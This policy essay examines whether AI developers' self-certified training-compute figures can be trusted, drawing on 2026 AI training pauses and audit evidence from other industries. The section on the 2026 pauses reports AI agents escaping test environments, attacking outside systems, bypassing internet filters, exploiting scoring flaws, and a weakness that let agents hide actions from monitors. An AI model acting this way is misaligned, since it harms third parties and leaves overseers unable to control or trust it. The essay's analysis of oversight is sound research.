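The two American companies did not become more open about compute in 2026. Each published a long statement in August about problems with its newest models, but neither statement includes a FLOP total or chip count for any of those models.

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underlying R1-Zero, gives enough figures for an outsider to estimate the training compute and check the estimate. It reports 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula yields about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. It also reports 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training on Nvidia's H800, an export version of the H100 with the same peak rate for this kind of arithmetic. Together, these figures imply a believable utilisation of about 35 per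 cent of the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit numbers, and the utilisation is half that when measured against the 8-bit peak, which is also believable.

DeepSeek supplied all of these numbers, however, so their agreement shows only that its account is consistent. The report also says that its cost figures exclude earlier research and experiments. This is normal, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. But readers can't tell from the report whether DeepSeek had trained a larger model and kept it private.

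When a developer publishes less, researchers have to estimate. Epoch AI, which maintains a large database of such estimates, uses whichever of the two counting methods the available facts allow, assuming a utilisation figure if necessary. If it has too little information for either method, it can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose training compute is known. Epoch labels each estimate by confidence. The most confident estimates should be within about a factor of three of the true value, the next group within a factor of ten, and the most speculative within a factor of thirty.

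Small gaps in knowledge are enough to produce such errors. Suppose a company says it trained a model on 100,000 H100 chips over "a few months". Three months at 40 per cent utilisation comes to about 3×10²⁶ FLOP. But if the run lasted between two and four months, at between 20 and 60 per cent utilisation, the total could be anywhere from 1×10²⁶ to 6×10²⁶. That range is narrow enough to show that the model probably exceeds California's threshold, but too wide to show whether the company kept to a limit of 4×10²⁶.

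Test scores are an even weaker basis for checking a limit. A high score may mean that the developer used more compute than it declared, or that it found a better algorithm. A company that had broken the limit could always claim to have found a better algorithm, and an honest company could sometimes say the same truthfully.

No public estimate of the compute used to train the closed models of 2026 appears precise enough to test a declaration. Sacks's figure of about 10²⁷ FLOP is a round number for the leading models as a group. If Epoch's lowest confidence level applied to it, the true total for any one model could be anywhere from 3×10²⁵ to 3×10²⁸ FLOP. A model at the bottom of that range would meet the two loosest proposed caps, while one at the top would exceed every proposed cap by at least a factor of thirty.

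### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. Both companies then said they had paused some of their training.

| Announced | What the company said it paused | What it excluded | Restart |
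|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment; its largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two-week pause had ended by the announcement; largest run was still on hold |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks | Lower-risk environments | Most had resumed by the announcement |
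| OpenAI, 25 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Less capable models | 1 October |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the first announcement of the two-week pause, described it as already finished but gave neither its first day nor its last. It also described the safeguards that had replaced the old arrangements, including stronger isolation from the internet and monitoring that used about 20 per cent as much compute as the activity it watched. A company that only wanted good publicity would not need to invent this much detail, and the extra compute makes the account more believable. But the account is stronger evidence that OpenAI improved its safeguards than that particular chips stopped training for 14 days.

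The pause also covered only "some aspects" of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and OpenAI didn't say that it had stopped pre-training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some of their work but that neither was stopping.

Axios also reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said that the company had suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after the incidents and that most reinforcement learning had since resumed. Given those dates, the pause was probably already under way when Axios described Anthropic as not needing one. The two positions may be compatible, since Anthropic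 may have meant that it didn't need a broader halt. Before that disclosure, nobody outside the company could tell from its public statements whether part of its training had stopped.

*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. Anthropic's own statement also disclosed earlier interruptions. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model learned to exploit flaws in its scoring. In April it stopped all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month, and its staff found problems in more than a tenth of those environments.

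These admissions are useful, and Anthropic made some of them without pressure from an outside incident. A compute certificate would depend on facts like these. Some counting rules would include the computation used in the three discarded days, but Anthropic didn't say how much that was. It did report that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms. In a later review of the incidents, Anthropic added that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. If internal reviewers can miss a problem they are looking for, a developer could also certify compliance sincerely and be wrong.

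OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in a training run was supposed to have no live internet access but found a gap in the filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The run did not stop automatically, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

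A month earlier, OpenAI had said that it expected its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes. That rule applied only to alerts in the highest category, and the September alert may not have been one, so the delay doesn't prove that staff broke the rule. But it does show how a written safeguard can differ from what happens in practice. The public knows of the delay because OpenAI reported it.

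The scope of this second pause is less clear. OpenAI said it would halt "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The words "with tool-use" might apply to everything on that list or only to inference. If they apply to everything, pre-training could have continued, since it doesn't normally involve tools. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the decision as a halt to development, which suggests that the pause also covered training without tools.

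OpenAI's later account supports the narrower reading, though not conclusively. On 23 October it said that it had resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not list pre-training as resumed. The full pause may also have been shorter than 11 days. Eleven days before 1 October was 20 September, the date of the incident, but OpenAI first stopped only the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest.

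The public learned of the restart 22 days after it happened. Throughout that period, anyone who relied on OpenAI's September statement could have believed that its most capable models were still idle. The delay broke no commitment, because OpenAI hadn't promised to announce the restart immediately. The timing of such an announcement would matter more if the developer had promised to stop training.

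Outsiders could confirm some of the events around these pauses, because the agents had affected other people's systems. Condon quoted a spokesperson for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, who said that agents had accessed no nonpublic information there. The evaluator Transluce reported that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, which OpenAI had not confirmed. Outsiders can't confirm a training run in this way if it stays inside the company's data centres. Even someone who could see a data centre's electricity use might not notice a pause, because the chips can switch from training to serving customers.

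A pause doesn't in itself limit training compute. Unless the developer abandons the model, as OpenAI did with the one in the September incident, it can restart the run and reach the same total a few weeks later. The episode does show that both companies will voluntarily report embarrassing facts about their training, even when the disclosures invite criticism from lawmakers. But no outside record exists to check their accounts of the pauses' length and scope, and neither company volunteered anything about the compute involved.

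### The White House accord

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that the accord's four layers of internal and outside checks should give people more confidence that the companies' technology will work as intended. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), turning the accord's steps into law may eventually make sense.

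The case for the accord is that a voluntary system can start sooner than a law and give companies practice with outside auditors. The accord also commits rivals to the same basic structure, so a company that spends money on auditors is less likely to fall behind. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common auditor and specifies no single method of testing. Two companies could therefore pass quite different audits and make the same public claim. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, which could make the audits more alike if they publish the results.

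The four commitments cover what models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They don't mention training compute. The internal team could do the work of a compute review group, because its job already includes checking controls during training. But an auditor could approve every control in the accord without learning how many chips the company owns.

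### Evaluators inside the companies

Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed closer outside checking in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for evaluators from independent organisations to work inside AI companies, and for coordination within the industry and between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, and Altman said OpenAI would match it.

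Embedded evaluators could watch training as it happens and talk to the people running it, while an auditor who arrives months later has to rely more on the records the company kept. If an embedded evaluator had been at OpenAI in September, they could have co-signed the company's statement about the pause, and someone outside its chain of command would have known the restart date.

A pilot review at OpenAI gives this argument some support. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified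 the fixes, so the evidence for them still came from the company.

The pledges also depend on terms the company can influence, such as who the evaluators are, which systems they may enter and what they may publish. Some secrecy is reasonable. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, Altman said that OpenAI would be as transparent as it could about the summer's incidents but that other companies should decide whether to disclose their own vulnerabilities. But an evaluator who needs permission to publish may know that a statement is false and be unable to say so.

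A legal duty would make access and disclosure less dependent on the company's goodwill. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* called for changes to SB 53 that would require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. This would extend the law to work done before release, but developers would still do the monitoring themselves, and they would be looking for dangerous behaviour. Federal support for anything that slows development looks doubtful, since Trump said after the September pause that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

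The evaluator pledges concern safety and don't include a count of training compute. Anthropic has said that any pacing across the industry should be "legible and verifiable". Embedded evaluators could help with this if a company let them compare its scheduler logs with its chip inventory. They would also need the company's contracts for rented chips, which an evaluator brought in to watch for misbehaving agents would not normally have a reason to see.

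## What experiments and field data from other industries show

Nobody has yet checked an AI developer's compute certificate against the compute it actually used, and outsiders can rarely check the Pentagon's conclusions about its own treaty compliance. In some other industries, people have measured again what a company or its auditor had reported. The best of this evidence comes from factories in western India.

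### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chooses and pays a certified private auditor. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the results to the plant and the regulator. An auditor may serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and can lose its certification for a false report.

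Despite these safeguards, regulators, auditors and plants all considered the reports unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but proper testing at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial, run with the state regulator, of a different arrangement. The trial covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, mostly in textiles. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one.

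Under the new arrangement, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant couldn't choose another. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

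Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old arrangement. They didn't warn the auditors or give the results to the regulator, so the researchers could compare honest measurements with auditors' reports in both groups. The percentages below are approximate and derived from the researchers' regression estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
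|---|---|---|
| Measured by the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Reported by the auditors | 84% | 67% |
| Falsely reported as compliant | 29% | 5% |

The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. The old reports had been least accurate for soot and other particles in chimney gas. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, which is low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious.

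These figures also let us roughly estimate how informative a report of compliance was, if we assume that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. Under the old arrangement, 56 per cent of all readings were within the limit, compared with about 66 per cent of those reported as compliant. Under the new arrangement, the shares were 62 per cent and about 92 per cent. Both groups had the same form and legal limit.

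Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new arrangement than at plants under the old one. This makes it unlikely that the trial simply attracted more honest auditors.

### Why the trial matters for self-certification

The Gujarat trial compared two kinds of outside audit, so it didn't test self-certification directly. But the auditors under the old arrangement had their own businesses, other clients and a state certification to lose, and they still tended to report what the plant wanted. A plant's employees would have had less independence. They might have reported more accurately if they faced prosecution for a false report, or if they knew of problems a visitor would miss, but the trial provides no evidence that they would.

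The Gujarat experiment is also a warning about third-party audits. The old arrangement there resembles the White House accord, under which AI companies hire their own auditors. Rotation and professional certification weren't enough to make Gujarat's audits reliable. Duflo and colleagues can't say which of their changes mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing.

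Pollution improved less than the accuracy of the reports did. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement than at plants in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Capping the readings from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters.

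The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily have been chance. The way the regulator punished violations probably explains why the rise was so small. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was between one and one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly above the limit therefore had little to fear from reporting honestly. A compute limit would have the same weakness if the authority did not consider small overruns worth punishing.

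The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that auditors and the people who checked them might have colluded if it had run longer. They tentatively estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

### Companies that report their own violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried to get companies to monitor their own compliance. Under its Audit Policy, which began in 1995, it reduces or waives fines for companies that find a violation, report it promptly and correct it. It also gives them a loose assurance that it won't refer the case for criminal prosecution. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under it between 1997 and 2003, according to Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*.

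A report of this kind differs from a compute certificate in that the company is admitting it broke a rule, which is usually more believable than a claim that it didn't. The policy is still useful evidence because, like a certificate, it depends on employees looking for violations and telling their managers.

Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these companies less. Toffel and Short concluded that the reduced scrutiny was justified, and that self-reporting could help regulators decide where to send inspectors.

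The result depends heavily on which companies choose to report themselves. A well-run company is more likely to find its violations, disclose them and fix the underlying problem, and it might have improved without the policy. An earlier version of Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* separated facilities by past record. After committing to self-policing, those with clean records had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but the researchers found no such improvement among those with worse records.

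Compliance records are also difficult to use in judging the policy, because inspectors who visit a company less often will find fewer violations there even if nothing has changed. Inspectors may also reward a company's openness by overlooking minor faults, a possibility that Toffel and Short raised in their first draft. The fall in toxic releases is harder to explain this way, so some of the improvement among the better companies was probably real. Without random assignment, nobody can say how much of it the policy caused.

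*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies reported themselves with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork, so Pfaff and Sanchirico questioned the EPA's claim that the number of disclosures showed the policy was working. A developer under a compute limit could similarly admit a late log or a small counting error and gain a reputation for candour while hiding a prohibited run. It would have even more reason to do this if the authority responded to such admissions with fewer inspections.

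### When self-policing worked better

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether companies kept their promises to regulate themselves. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. Companies were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Companies with poor past records were significantly less likely to keep it.

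Close surveillance helped while explicit threats did not, plausibly because a company expecting regular inspections needs its internal checks to work, whereas a company that promises reform to escape a particular penalty has already got what it wanted. The study was observational, so other differences between the companies may also have mattered.

A compute agreement could include the same surveillance, but the voluntary commitment would be hard to reproduce because every developer would have to certify, including those that had opposed the limit and signed only because the law required it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on a company's existing motivation to comply but can't replace traditional enforcement.

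Inspections may also make companies more willing to admit violations. In a 2007 review, Toffel and Short cited their own finding that facilities were more likely to report themselves after an inspection or prosecution. Other research on the Audit Policy has found no such link, so this is less certain than the finding about past records. Toffel and Short also reported that earlier evaluations of voluntary programmes, including those run by industry associations, had generally found very little effect.

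### Defence contractors and their own cybersecurity

US defence contractors often hold information that is sensitive but not classified, such as technical drawings of weapons parts. Their contracts require them to protect it with specified security measures. For years, the Department of Defense mostly accepted contractors' word that they had done so.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes a 2019 audit of a sample of contractors. The department's inspector general found that they didn't consistently apply the required controls. Weaknesses included missing multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and poor management of known software flaws. We can't infer from the sample how many contractors across the whole industry had made false claims.

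A later case shows that an inaccurate self-assessment can become a false statement. In January 2021, the contractor MORSECORP gave itself a security score of 104, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that the correct score was −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case, which a whistleblower had started.

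The original score might have been an honest mistake by people who didn't understand the requirements, but that doesn't explain why the company left it uncorrected for eleven months after the consultant's warning. The case supports fining companies for false certificates. It also shows how long a false score can remain in place when nobody outside the company checks it, since in this case someone inside had to report it.

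The department responded to these problems with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The first version, published in 2020, called for outside assessment at every level, although Mitch and colleagues describe it as allowing contractors to attest to their own compliance. In 2021 the department restored self-assessment for less sensitive work, partly to reduce costs for small businesses.

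| CMMC level | Information the contractor holds | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | An accredited outside assessor or, for some contracts, the contractor, every three years |
| 3 | The most sensitive unclassified information | Government assessors, every three years |

A senior company official must also affirm continued compliance every year, so every level still includes some self-certification. The department scheduled the wider use of outside assessments for November 2026, so it is too early to tell whether they work better. At the second level, contractors also choose and pay their assessors. Accreditation may discourage dishonest assessments, but Gujarat's auditors needed certification too.

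Sorting contractors by the sensitivity of their information makes sense when there are tens of thousands of them. Relying on self-assessment would be harder to defend for the largest AI developers, because they would fall into the highest-risk group under any similar system.

### Boeing employees who certified for the government

Aviation offers a closer comparison with a compliance review group. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can authorise an aircraft manufacturer's employees to decide on its behalf whether parts of a design meet the safety rules. When a House of Representatives committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them.

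The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor at a time to detect whether the nose was too high. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings activated the software repeatedly, and the crews lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

The House committee's 2020 report describes a simulator test Boeing ran in 2012. A company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The committee found that some employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew of the test but didn't report it to the agency.

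In 2016, after the early reviews, Boeing also expanded MCAS to work at lower speeds and move the tail further. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change but that key certification engineers did not. A compute review group could likewise be unaware that a team has changed a training run midway.

Boeing's 2016 survey suggests why internal reviewers may have stayed quiet. Of the employees with delegated authority who responded, 39 per cent perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. They had a formal duty to the FAA, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers.

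In January 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The agreement cost the company more than $2.5 billion, much of it in compensation to airlines. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Anyone designing an agreement on compute limits that relies on individuals' fear of prison has to account for how difficult such cases are to prove.

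The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades before the crashes, and flying became much safer during that time, so the crashes don't show that delegation always fails. The companies' engineers also often knew more about a new design than the FAA's staff did. In January 2020, an expert committee advising the Transportation Department judged the overall certification system effective and recommended improving it. Congress kept delegation when it changed the law later that year, but gave the FAA more control over who could do the delegated work and strengthened the ban on interfering with them.

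We can't estimate from one disaster how often internal certification is wrong. But Boeing had specialist reviewers with legal authority, a regulator entitled to see their work and an obvious commercial interest in avoiding crashes, and these didn't ensure that a known danger was reported to the people who needed to know. An AI developer would have weaker commercial reasons to stay under a compute limit than Boeing had to avoid crashes, because exceeding the limit might produce a better product.

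### Self-certified privacy under Safe Harbor

Between 2000 and 2015, American companies could certify themselves under Safe Harbor, an agreement that let them receive personal data from the European Union. EU law restricts transfers to countries that don't protect such data adequately. A company joined by telling the US Department of Commerce that it followed a set of privacy principles, and had to renew the statement every year.

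The company could verify this through an outside review or its own assessment. If it assessed itself, a corporate officer or another authorised representative had to sign a statement at least once a year. If a company broke its promise, the Federal Trade Commission could take action against it for deceiving the public. This arrangement closely resembles a signed compute certificate with penalties for lying.

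Many companies failed even simple requirements. When Chris Connolly of the consultancy Galexia checked the official list in 2008, it had 1,597 entries, but only 1,109 organisations were current members, and only 348 of those met the most basic requirements for handling complaints and disputes. Connolly found these failures from public websites and privacy policies, without access to any company's internal records.

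Some members may have left out information through carelessness rather than an intention to misuse data. Still, fewer than a third passed such an easy check, which gave Europeans little assurance that members were keeping the promises outsiders couldn't check. The Federal Trade Commission didn't bring its first Safe Harbor case until 2009, nine years after the scheme began.

Outside reviewers weren't always reliable either. TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals, including one for Safe Harbor, promised to recheck its customers every year. In 2014 it settled the Federal Trade Commission's charge that it had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013.

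The European Court of Justice struck down the EU's approval of Safe Harbor in October 2015, mainly because of American authorities' access to Europeans' data rather than dishonesty by companies. The court did not object to self-certification in itself, but said its reliability depended on effective ways to detect and punish violations. The agreement's successors have kept self-certification, presumably because approving thousands of companies individually would be slow and expensive.

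### A comparison across security regimes

Mitch and colleagues looked for patterns in how the United States makes private organisations protect dangerous materials and sensitive information. Their cases include nuclear power, chemical plants, the electricity grid, payment cards and health records. They interviewed 17 people from government, AI and cybersecurity. They concluded that self-assessment alone isn't enough to ensure compliance.

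In health privacy, the government initially relied mostly on organisations to assess their own security. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic protection for electronic records. The government had relied on self-assessment partly because it had too few staff to do anything else. The law covers more than a million organisations, and the office that enforces it had only 60 investigators at one point.

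Outside checks didn't always solve the problem. Businesses that handle payment cards undergo automated scans for security flaws, but researchers found that some scanners missed known weaknesses, so companies could be certified while serious flaws remained. Delays in the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies led some agencies to use services that hadn't passed the checks.

The RAND researchers then proposed four ways to govern AI security. The proposals address theft, sabotage and misuse rather than compute limits, but they cover a useful range, from government inspection to voluntary action.

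| Model | Who checks compliance | Expected security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | Government inspectors and auditors | High | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Outside assessors, with government approval | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
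| Self-regulation with government cooperation | No required check | Low | Low | Low |

In the fourth model, the government would help developers write standards, share intelligence about threats, vet employees and test defences. This could help developers that wanted better security but lacked the information to achieve it. It wouldn't add oversight, because developers could still choose their own practices. Similar cooperation on a compute limit might produce better tools for counting compute, but it wouldn't reveal a developer that used them dishonestly.

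The ratings are the researchers' judgments rather than measured results. Mitch and colleagues say that public data on security performance were too limited to establish which regimes worked best. Their evidence against unsupported self-assessment is stronger, because auditors found violations in organisations that had claimed to comply. But nobody ran a comparison like the one in Gujarat, so we don't know how many violations outside checks would have prevented.

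### What carries over to training compute

The small number of frontier developers weakens the usual case for self-certification. A regulator can't visit a million health organisations every year, but it could place inspectors at each of a few AI companies for far less than the cost of a large training run. Inspecting every company would be harder under a low compute limit, because many more companies could exceed it.

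The small number of developers would also make some of the Gujarat reforms harder to copy. An authority could assign auditors at random, but if only a few audit firms understood large training runs, each would expect to audit the same developers again. Paying auditors from a central fund would mean they no longer depended directly on the developers for their fees, but they would still want to stay on good terms with them.

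The sums involved in AI are also much larger. In Gujarat, the highest and lowest accuracy payments differed by 17,500 rupees, or about $350, per audit. An AI developer could offer an auditor far more than any reasonable bonus for accuracy, so the authority would need to rely more on criminal penalties, repeated measurements by separate teams and the threat of exclusion from future work. How large a penalty must be depends on the chance of detection, and formal models of deterrence describe this relationship precisely.

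Factory emissions are easier to measure than training compute. An inspector can sample the same chimney again ten days later and expect a broadly comparable result. Once a training run has ended, most of the evidence is in the developer's logs. Rerunning part of the training from a saved copy of the model is only a partial equivalent, since it can't reveal a run that the developer didn't report.

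Around 30 per cent of the plants in Gujarat filed no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old arrangement, these included especially dirty plants. The regulator did know where the plants were. An authority enforcing a compute limit would need similarly complete information about chips, including rented ones, to tell who had failed to report.

Suspicious patterns in reported compute would also be less informative. In Gujarat, the cluster of readings just below the pollution limit was an early sign of fabrication, and the repeated measurements confirmed it. An honest AI developer might stop a run just below a compute limit because extra training improves the model. With only a few certificates a year, an authority couldn't tell careful planning from false reporting from the totals alone.

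Finally, a polluting plant can reduce its emissions after being caught, and the Gujarat trial measured that kind of improvement. A developer that has exceeded a compute limit already has the prohibited model. It can delete the model, but an inspector may not be able to tell whether the developer kept a copy. Checks that discover most violations within a year or two could work reasonably well for wastewater but still come too late for a training run that lasts 37 days.

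## When a false certificate pays: the theory of self-reporting

A developer that has exceeded a compute limit can admit it or sign a false certificate. Economists and game theorists have modelled choices of this kind. Their models show what the choice depends on, though they can't predict what a particular company will do. The sums and percentages in the examples below are illustrative.

### What a reader learns from a certificate

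Suppose 90 of 100 developers comply with the limit and 10 don't. If all 100 certify, a reader who sees one developer's certificate should still think it 90 per cent likely that the developer complies.

Now suppose that internal review groups refuse to certify 60 per cent of the violators. Four of the ten still get a certificate, so readers see 94 certificates, of which 90 are true:

90 ÷ (90 + 10 × 0.4) = 90 ÷ 94 ≈ 96%

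The increase depends entirely on the 60 per cent refusal rate, which outsiders can't observe. If half the violators hid the run from their review groups, and the groups refused 60 per cent of the other violators, seven violators would certify. Belief in compliance should then rise only to about 93 per cent.

A refusal is also informative, but less conclusive than it looks. If the groups also wrongly refused 5 per cent of compliant developers, an average of 4.5 compliant developers and 6 violators would have no certificate, so a developer without one would still have a 43 per cent chance of being compliant.

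### How large the penalty must be

A false certificate doesn't pay when

p × F > G

where p is the probability that the authority detects the violation, F is the penalty and G is what the developer gains by exceeding the limit. With a gain of $2 billion and a 25 per cent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $8 billion. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover, the ceiling in the EU AI Act for the largest providers, would cost a company with a turnover of $50 billion only $1.5 billion. That is less than the gain, so the violation would pay even if detection were certain.

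This calculation assumes that the developer keeps the gain after detection. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses arms control treaties under which a violator profits only if it escapes detection. The condition is then p × F > (1 − p) × G, which lowers the necessary penalty by exactly G.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the developer keeps the $2 billion gain | Penalty needed if detection removes the gain |
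|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 billion | $18 billion |
| 25% | $8 billion | $6 billion |
| 50% | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| 75% | $2.7 billion | $0.7 billion |

If the authority could make the developer delete the model and give up everything it had gained, the $1.5 billion fine would be enough once the chance of detection passed 57 per cent. If the developer kept a hidden copy of the model, the figures in the middle column would apply again.

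Repeated audits can raise the chance of detection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices 80 per cent of the faults in those 8. The chance of finding a particular fault is 32 per cent in one audit and 69 per cent over three yearly audits. But the 69 per cent figure assumes that the fault stays in place and that the audits are independent. A training run ends within weeks or months, and an auditor who overlooks a rented cluster this year may well overlook it next year.

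A violator can also choose where to cheat. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the chance that a verification system detects a violation is therefore roughly the chance at its weakest point. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations on declared chips but only 5 per cent on hidden ones, the 5 per cent applies, and the penalty in the example rises to $40 billion.

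If the chance of detection at the weakest point is zero, no finite penalty is enough to deter false reports. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proves this for insurance customers who misreport their risk. Its remedies include improving the checks and no longer accepting reports that nobody can check. A compute agreement could likewise refuse certificates from developers that train on chips inspectors can't reach.

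### Lower penalties for those who confess

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyzes how an authority should treat people who admit a violation. In the basic model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act, and some benefit from it more than others. The authority examines people at random and fines those it finds guilty. Everyone knows the chance of an examination, examinations are always accurate, and people care only about the average cost to themselves.

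A violator will confess if the penalty for confessing is no higher than the chance of an examination times the full fine. With a 25 per cent chance and an $8 billion fine, that limit is $2 billion. Kaplow and Shavell prove that if the authority sets the penalty for confessing at this limit, the same people commit the act as before, because it costs them $2 billion on average either way. But the authority no longer has to examine those who confess, so it gets the same deterrence for less money.

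Low fines leave little room for such a discount. If the full fine is $1.5 billion, the reduced one can't exceed $375 million, so an authority that offered only to halve the fine would get no confessions. Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small.

The scheme gets violators to confess but does not reduce their number. Under a compute limit, a developer could pay the $2 billion and keep the model, so the limit would become a price. Requiring deletion would prevent this but make confession less attractive. If the developer loses the model whenever the authority learns of the violation, staying silent costs an average of 25 per cent of $10 billion, or $2.5 billion. A developer that confesses already loses the $2 billion gain, so the fine for confessing could be no more than $0.5 billion.

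The saving is also small if violations are rare. If a tenth of developers exceed the limit and all of them confess, the authority saves only a tenth of its examinations.

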